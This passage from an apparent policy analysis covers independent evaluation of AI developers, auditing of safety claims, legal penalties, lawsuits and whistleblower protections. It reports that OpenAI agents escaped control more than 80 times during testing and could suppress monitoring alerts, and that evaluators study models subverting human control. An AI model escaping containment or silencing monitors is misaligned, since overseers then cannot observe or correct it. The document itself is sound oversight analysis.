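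The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with its own testers and a budget that doesn't depend on the companies, but it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The EU AI Office has had that power since August. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

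In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept the promise with one organization, and OpenAI had started something narrower.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's access arrangement is separate from the 11-week study, which began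 before the pledge.

Other evaluators that work with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially. The company's choice of the consultancy Accenture fits those criteria poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. American rules already bar a listed company's auditor from having a direct business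 relationship with it. METR takes no fee but relies on developers for access, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16.

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and intends to assess the company's monitoring.
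- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four partners seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied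 that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. This keeps unverified claims out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI some control over the leads that interviews are supposed to produce. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

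A dispute in October probably made employees more cautious. OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, giving evaluators better formal access will achieve less than it should.

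### What an auditor could attest

So far, developers have invited their own reviewers. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. In September, OpenAI announced its support for two California bills that had passed the legislature. AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence, and SB 813 provides for a way to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risk. In the White House accord of September 29, leading developers agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and each company picks its own reviewer.

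Accountants already have a method for checking statements about the future. Under American professional standards, an accountant can examine a company's profit forecast and give an opinion on whether its assumptions are suitably supported and provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The accountant must also warn that actual results may differ.

An auditor could treat "we believe the catastrophic risk is low" in much the same way. It could check whether the developer ran the listed tests on the version it released, set the passing score beforehand, and monitored as much activity as it claims. It could also check whether contrary results reached the person who approved the release. With enough expertise, it could judge whether the assumptions were reasonable, as METR did, but it could not attest that the risk is low.

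An auditor can compare a company's profit forecasts with its results every quarter and learn which companies are habitually too optimistic. A forecast that no catastrophe will happen gives an auditor almost no such record to judge by. Auditors could instead score developers on smaller predictions, such as how often users will get past a new safeguard or when a model will reach the next threshold.

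Annual audits will be slow for this industry. Anthropic released at least four models between June and September 2026, so auditors would often examine models that customers had stopped using. The audits would be more useful for checking the company's procedures, which change less often.

### What a false statement can cost

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum or usual sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
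| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly public prosecutors | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first; over $50,000 for each later breach |
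| Securities laws | The SEC | Fines, repayment of gains, bans on executives |
| Securities laws | Shareholders | Their provable losses |

If a false reassurance is worth $50 million to a company, and there is a 10% chance that anyone will prove it false, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make the lie unprofitable. SB 53's $1 million penalty is far below that. An EU fine based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue could reach about $135 million, and considerably more on its 2026 revenue. The EU can also fine a company for giving the AI Office misleading information, even if the public never sees it. Only shareholders' claims could plausibly reach billions of dollars.

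Almost all of the SEC's cases about AI claims have punished companies for exaggerating what their technology could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which needed human help. It also sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app he presented as automated while contractors completed the purchases by hand.

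Such cases are comparatively easy to prove, because investigators can count the orders that people handled. To prove that a developer understated a danger, investigators would have to show what the company knew about something that may not have happened yet. Shareholders have also challenged claims about capabilities. In 2025 some sued Apple, alleging that it had overstated how soon a more capable version of its assistant Siri would be ready. No shareholders are known to have sued a frontier developer over its statements about catastrophic risk.

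The FTC could act against some of those statements. It can challenge claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that advertises its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry could also be asked for its evidence. But the FTC protects consumers, so it would find it harder to act against a misleading statement about a model that the developer never sold.

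### Three tests in progress

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having High cybersecurity capability. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had broken the law by departing from its framework and not putting them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

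A company's reading of its own ambiguous rule deserves some skepticism when the other reading would have delayed a product. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot, and no penalty is publicly known. Because OpenAI adopted a separate framework for SB 53 in May, a similar departure from its Preparedness Framework might now break a public commitment but not the law.

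California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it kept tests under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

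The state brought its two claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and the Unfair Competition Law sets no fixed ceiling on the total penalty. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring a penalty of only $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

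OpenAI's spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may affect what the court orders, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT, which accuses OpenAI and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

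The third test is the FTC's industry-wide investigation, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed it to Reuters on September 30. The agency has not announced any charges, and an investigation can end without them.

### What whistleblowers can safely say

Employees may know that a statement is false long before an auditor or prosecutor does. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against staff whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects these employees when they report concerns, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway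 for legitimate reasons.

The protection in SB 53 covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so it might not have helped Balesni and Korbak if they are right about why OpenAI dismissed them. Adding embedded evaluators to the list would fix an odd gap, since developers are inviting them in to hear this kind of information.

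Securities law gives employees more reason to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties in a case exceed $1 million, and it bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff under that rule. Anthropic's employees gained protection when the company listed, because federal law shields workers at listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, even internally. The report has to concern investors, so a researcher who thinks a model endangers the public, but that the prospectus describes the danger accurately, would need to rely on SB 53.

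### Whether liability makes companies say less

OpenAI's experience in November gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the state cited the company's own reports, including one that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The count of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. Some lawyers at other developers will respond by advising their companies to count fewer incidents.

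However, the state also alleges that OpenAI withheld detailed information about the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. If so, OpenAI was already holding back information before anyone had sued it over those incidents. Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in a document that carries little legal risk, and chose the wording that sounded more reassuring.

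Anthropic was more forthcoming in its prospectus, the document that carried the most liability, and warned there that dramatic acceleration might be imminent. Liability may not be the whole explanation, because the warning was also attractive to investors, METR was about to publish, and the pace may have increased in between. Still, the warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal risk mainly keeps companies silent.

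Since the 1970s, aviation has treated honest reports of mistakes differently from the mistakes. American pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days and generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI would let a developer report its own escapes promptly without adding to its fines, but the developer would remain fully liable for false assurances. OpenAI could then have reported its 80 losses of control with little risk of a penalty, but it would still have had to defend what it told the public about its oversight.
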